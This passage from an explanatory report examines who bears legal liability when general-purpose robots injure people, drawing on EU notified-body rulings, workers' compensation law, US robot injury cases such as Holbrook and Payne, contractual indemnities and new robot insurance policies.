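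The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the devices themselves. But if the body has evidence that a device may not comply, it must do whatever is necessary to fulfil its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the Court saw protecting end users as the purpose of the notified body's role, but left national courts to decide whether those users can sue it.

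National courts had disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability before this ruling. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a French commercial court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013, whether or not the manufacturer had deceived it, while every German court that had considered the question found it not liable.

The ruling interprets medical device law, but a court could reason the same way about machinery. Suppose a notified body approved the quality system behind the warehouse robot's learning camera, then received several reports that the camera missed people crouching behind pallets, and did nothing. An injured worker would have a plausible claim where national law allows such claims. The claim would be much weaker if the camera worked well and the company had told the robot to pass screwdrivers, because the notified body never assessed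 that task. Many robots have no notified body to sue, because their manufacturers do the assessment themselves.

### Why workers often cannot sue their employer

The company that chose the new task may be the only party Anna cannot sue. Under workers' compensation, an insurer, a public fund or the employer pays for injuries at work without proof of fault, and in return the worker usually loses the right to sue the employer. Most US states have such a system. Germany's statutory accident insurance is similar, and an injured employee can normally sue the employer only for intentional harm. Some other EU countries let employees sue more freely.

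In July 2015, for example, a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a car-parts plant in Michigan. Her husband, William, received compensation payments until April 2016, when the employer stopped them, arguing that she had been acting outside the scope of her employment. He challenged the decision, and the employer settled for $125,000, according to *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, an opinion of the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan. Michigan law makes compensation the "exclusive remedy" against an employer, so William Holbrook sued six other companies, including the robots' maker and the integrator. His suit alleged that the robot should not have been able to reach her area, and that the accident itself proved a design defect and a failure of the safety systems, according to Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan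 Worker*.

One of the six, Flex-N-Gate, was an affiliate of the employer and tried to use the same protection. It argued that if the two companies were separate, it was not responsible for what Ventra's staff did, and if they were one company, the compensation law protected both. In November 2020, the court let the claim continue because there was evidence that Flex-N-Gate's employees had helped test and install the equipment. A company that helps set up a robot at an affiliate's site can therefore lose the protection its affiliate has.

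Workers benefit from compensation that doesn't require proof of fault, particularly when nobody recorded the order that led to an injury. But the bar on lawsuits weakens the employer's incentive to prevent injuries, even though the employer has the most control over new tasks. If Anna's employer has the robot pass her tools and she is injured, the employer may pay higher insurance premiums and perhaps a fine, while the manufacturer and integrator face the lawsuit. The bar does not apply to visitors, so a customer injured by the robot at the warehouse's collection counter can sue the company for negligence.

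### What happened in US robot cases

American courts have decided several cases about conventional industrial robots. In some, the employer had changed the workplace or a worker had not followed the safety procedures, so those cases are useful for thinking about a robot that is given a new task.

Michael Payne operated a robot cell that made aluminium wheels at a factory in Fayetteville, Arkansas. In September 1994, a co-worker found him pinned between the robot's gripper and a wheel inside a drilling machine, and he died two days later. The federal safety agency, OSHA, cited his employer for removing safety devices from the cell, but dropped the citation after the employer agreed to correct the problem. The employer concluded in its report that Payne had run the robot at 100% of its test speed while he was inside the cell, instead of the 25% that company rules required.

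Payne's family sued the robot's manufacturer, ABB, and lost, mainly for lack of evidence (*Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation, Inc*, US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, 1997). The family relied on five admissions by ABB but could not link any of them to the accident. For example, ABB admitted that the robot did not meet the national standard's definition of slow speed, but the robot had been running at full speed. ABB also admitted that the robot had no sensor to detect people entering its area. The court accepted that a missing safety device can be evidence of a defect, but the family had offered no expert evidence that this robot needed a sensor or that one would have saved Payne. The court also refused to infer a programming error merely from the possibility of one, so a claimant who blames an AI model for an unexpected movement could also lose for lack of evidence.

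Wanda Holbrook's case went better for the claimant. She worked on a line with six zones separated by retractable walls. A robot had got stuck reaching over a lowered wall, and she probably climbed over the wall to free it instead of opening the door to the next zone, which would have shut that zone down. Because the zone was still running, a robot from a third zone entered it with a new part and crushed her head. Within hours of her death, engineers reprogrammed the line so that opening any door stopped all of it.

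The integrator, Prodomax, argued that climbing the wall was misuse. In September 2021, the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan refused to dismiss the product liability claims on that ground. Under Michigan law, misuse protects a manufacturer only if the misuse was not reasonably foreseeable, and Prodomax's own engineering manager had explained that the walls were there to stop people crossing between zones. The lowered wall stood only 37 inches (94 cm) above a platform at the point where she probably crossed.

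The court also treated the line's control program as a product. William Holbrook had argued that programming was a service because he wanted to bring an ordinary negligence claim and avoid a legal cap on damages. The court held that he could sue only under Michigan's product liability statute, and dismissed the negligence claim. Injured people in the United States therefore cannot always fall back on a negligence claim. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) cautions that the ruling on software may be an outlier, because most courts that have considered the question have found that software is not a product. In a state that follows the majority, someone injured because of a faulty robot skill might have only a negligence claim against its developer.

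Moving a robot within a site can also lead to a dispute. In September 2025, Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, sued Tesla and FANUC America for $51 million, according to Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025). Hinterdobler alleges that a robot arm suddenly released and knocked him out while he and an engineer were taking the robot apart. He also alleges, according to Manufacturing Dive, that the robot was in an area "not designated for such equipment". If Tesla was his employer, it will probably invoke California's workers' compensation law, which could leave FANUC defending a case about where Tesla put the robot. Evidence may again be crucial, since The Independent reports that Hinterdobler says Tesla has refused to show him video of the incident.

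### How the usual defences fit a general-purpose robot

Misuse is the defence least suited to general-purpose robots. A company that sells a robot to do whatever its owner asks can hardly call an ordinary request misuse. The reasoning in *Holbrook* makes the defence even harder, because any safeguard against a particular misuse, such as training the AI model to refuse to hand over knives, shows that the manufacturer foresaw that misuse.

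Leaving safeguards out for this reason would still be a poor strategy for a manufacturer, because the Michigan test also covers misuse that the manufacturer should have known about, and a missing safeguard may itself be a design defect.

Another defence in Michigan law may fit better. A manufacturer is not liable for harm from an inherent characteristic of a product if removing it would substantially reduce the product's usefulness. The court gave the example of a chainsaw, which is hard to protect against all misuse without defeating its purpose. A robot maker could argue that the ability to take on new tasks is such a characteristic. The argument is reasonable for the ability to grip many kinds of object. It fails if a cheap safeguard, such as a load sensor that stops the robot from lifting 15 kg, would have prevented the injury.

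The second common defence is that someone modified the product after the sale. New York courts do not hold a manufacturer liable if a later modification substantially altered the product and the accident would not otherwise have happened. A leading case, summarised in PastPaperHero's *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Div. of Package Mach. Co*, concerned a plastics machine sold with a safety gate. The buyer cut a 6-by-14-inch hole in the gate to feed a cord through continuously, and a 17-year-old worker later reached through the hole. The Arkansas Supreme Court likewise found that a manufacturer was not negligent when an alteration had removed its machine's built-in safeguard.

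Disabling the warehouse robot's load limit looks much like cutting a hole in a gate, but ordering the robot to pass tools does not, because the robot remains as the manufacturer sold it. Installing another company's skill falls between the two, and the manufacturer would have a stronger defence if the skill had bypassed a protective function than if it had only added a new movement. The manufacturer may therefore remain exposed to liability in the same cases where EU machinery law does not treat the buyer as a new manufacturer.

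Suppliers can also argue that they sold only a component. In *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc* (2006), a New York personal injury case, a group of robotics and automation companies appealed to the Appellate Division after the trial court refused to dismiss the claims against many of them. New York courts have since cited that appeal in support of dismissing a claim against a supplier whose parts were not defective and did not contribute to the accident. A supplier can also escape liability if it followed the buyer's design and that design revealed no inherent danger.

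This defence works for a company that makes a motor or gripper to order. The maker of a complete general-purpose robot can hardly use it, since its product is ready to work on delivery. It is less clear whether the supplier of an AI model can use it. The supplier sells a part of the robot, but it normally designs the model itself rather than following the robot maker's plans. And if the model chose the movement that hurt someone, the supplier cannot easily show that the model did not contribute to the injury.

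### How contracts move the cost

The companies that make, integrate and use a robot can agree in advance who will bear the cost of an injury. Suppose the warehouse robot's sale contract permits it to carry only boxes of up to 5 kg, excludes any other use from the warranty, and requires the buyer to reimburse (indemnify) the manufacturer for injuries from other uses. If the buyer has the robot pass tools and Anna wins €50,000 from the manufacturer for a resulting injury, the manufacturer can try to recover the money from the buyer. The warranty exclusion only lets the manufacturer refuse repairs, for example if the robot broke while carrying 15 kg.

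These terms do not limit what Anna, a visitor or a passer-by can claim, because none of them agreed to the terms. The contract only determines which company finally pays, and if the buyer goes bankrupt, the manufacturer's right to reimbursement may be worth nothing. Manufacturers also cannot easily rely on indemnities from private owners, because EU consumer law makes unfair standard terms unenforceable against consumers.

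A manufacturer can use an indemnity, the employer's written promise to reimburse it, to shift the cost of an injury back to the employer that chose the new task. Many US states let the manufacturer enforce that promise even though the injured worker cannot sue the employer. A manufacturer worried about new uses therefore has a strong reason to ask for an indemnity.

Large buyers may insist on the opposite arrangement. In the Holbrook case, Flex-N-Gate's standard terms required Prodomax to indemnify it and pay for its legal defence, but the standard terms that came with Prodomax's quotation did not. Flex-N-Gate replied to the quotation with a purchase order for almost $3.5 million that referred to its own terms. The companies built and ran the production line without settling the conflict. In October 2021, the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan ruled that a jury had to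 decide whether the quotation was a binding offer. If it was, the indemnity was not part of the contract.

The indemnity excluded injuries resulting from the buyer's own specifications, or from alteration or improper repair, maintenance or installation by others, but it did not mention new tasks. If the same wording covered a general-purpose robot, a company could give the robot a dangerous new job without altering anything and still ask the integrator to pay. An integrator should instead limit the indemnity to the tasks or conditions it validated.

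Courts can also read an indemnity narrowly. After a jury awarded more than $24 million to people injured in an accident involving a Nissan vehicle, Nissan tried to recover the award and its legal fees from Continental, which had supplied brake parts. Taft's *Sixth Circuit Narrowly Interprets Indemnity Provision in Auto Part Supply Contract* reports that the appeal court read Continental's promise narrowly. A robot maker that expects its AI supplier to pay for every bad decision by the model should say so explicitly in the contract.

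### What insurers offer

Insurance often determines whether an injured person gets paid. Standard motor, property and liability policies do not usually cover the risks of humanoid robots, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026).

Specialised insurance policies for robots began to appear in late 2026. In October, the insurer Tokio Marine HCC and the broker Adrian Flux launched what they call the UK's first household policy for humanoid robots, according to O’Hanlon's *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* (2026). The policy covers theft, damage, liability and malfunctions, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026). In November, the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido began offering cover to companies using robots that can work autonomously, according to Ziegler's *Japans größter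 Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein* (2026).

A buyer of any such policy needs to know whether it covers tasks outside the manufacturer's instructions, because "malfunction" may not include a robot correctly carrying out an unsuitable order. The daily pricing that PYMNTS reports for robots also doesn't vary with what the robot does that day. Unless the insurer restricts its tasks, a robot could move boxes in the morning and hand out screwdrivers in the afternoon for the same premium.

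Insurers also have to establish what went wrong. Yoav Levy, chief executive of the monitoring company Upstream, says in *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026) that an attack, faulty software and a wrong setting can all cause the same damage, and that each "can point to a different party and possibly a different policy". Levy has a commercial interest in this argument, because Upstream sells monitoring that would distinguish these causes and has two insurers among its backers. His point is sound, but he leaves out the case where someone gives the wrong job to a robot that is secure, free of faults and correctly set up. To identify that cause, an insurer would need a record of the instruction, which machinery law probably does not require the robot to keep.

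An insurer could make such a record a condition of cover, or refuse to cover tool handovers until an integrator has tested them. The insurer would then be setting an operating limit, and could set it much faster than a standards committee. But if the company ignored the condition and the robot injured a visitor, the insurer might refuse to pay. The company would then have to pay the visitor itself, and a small company might not have enough money.
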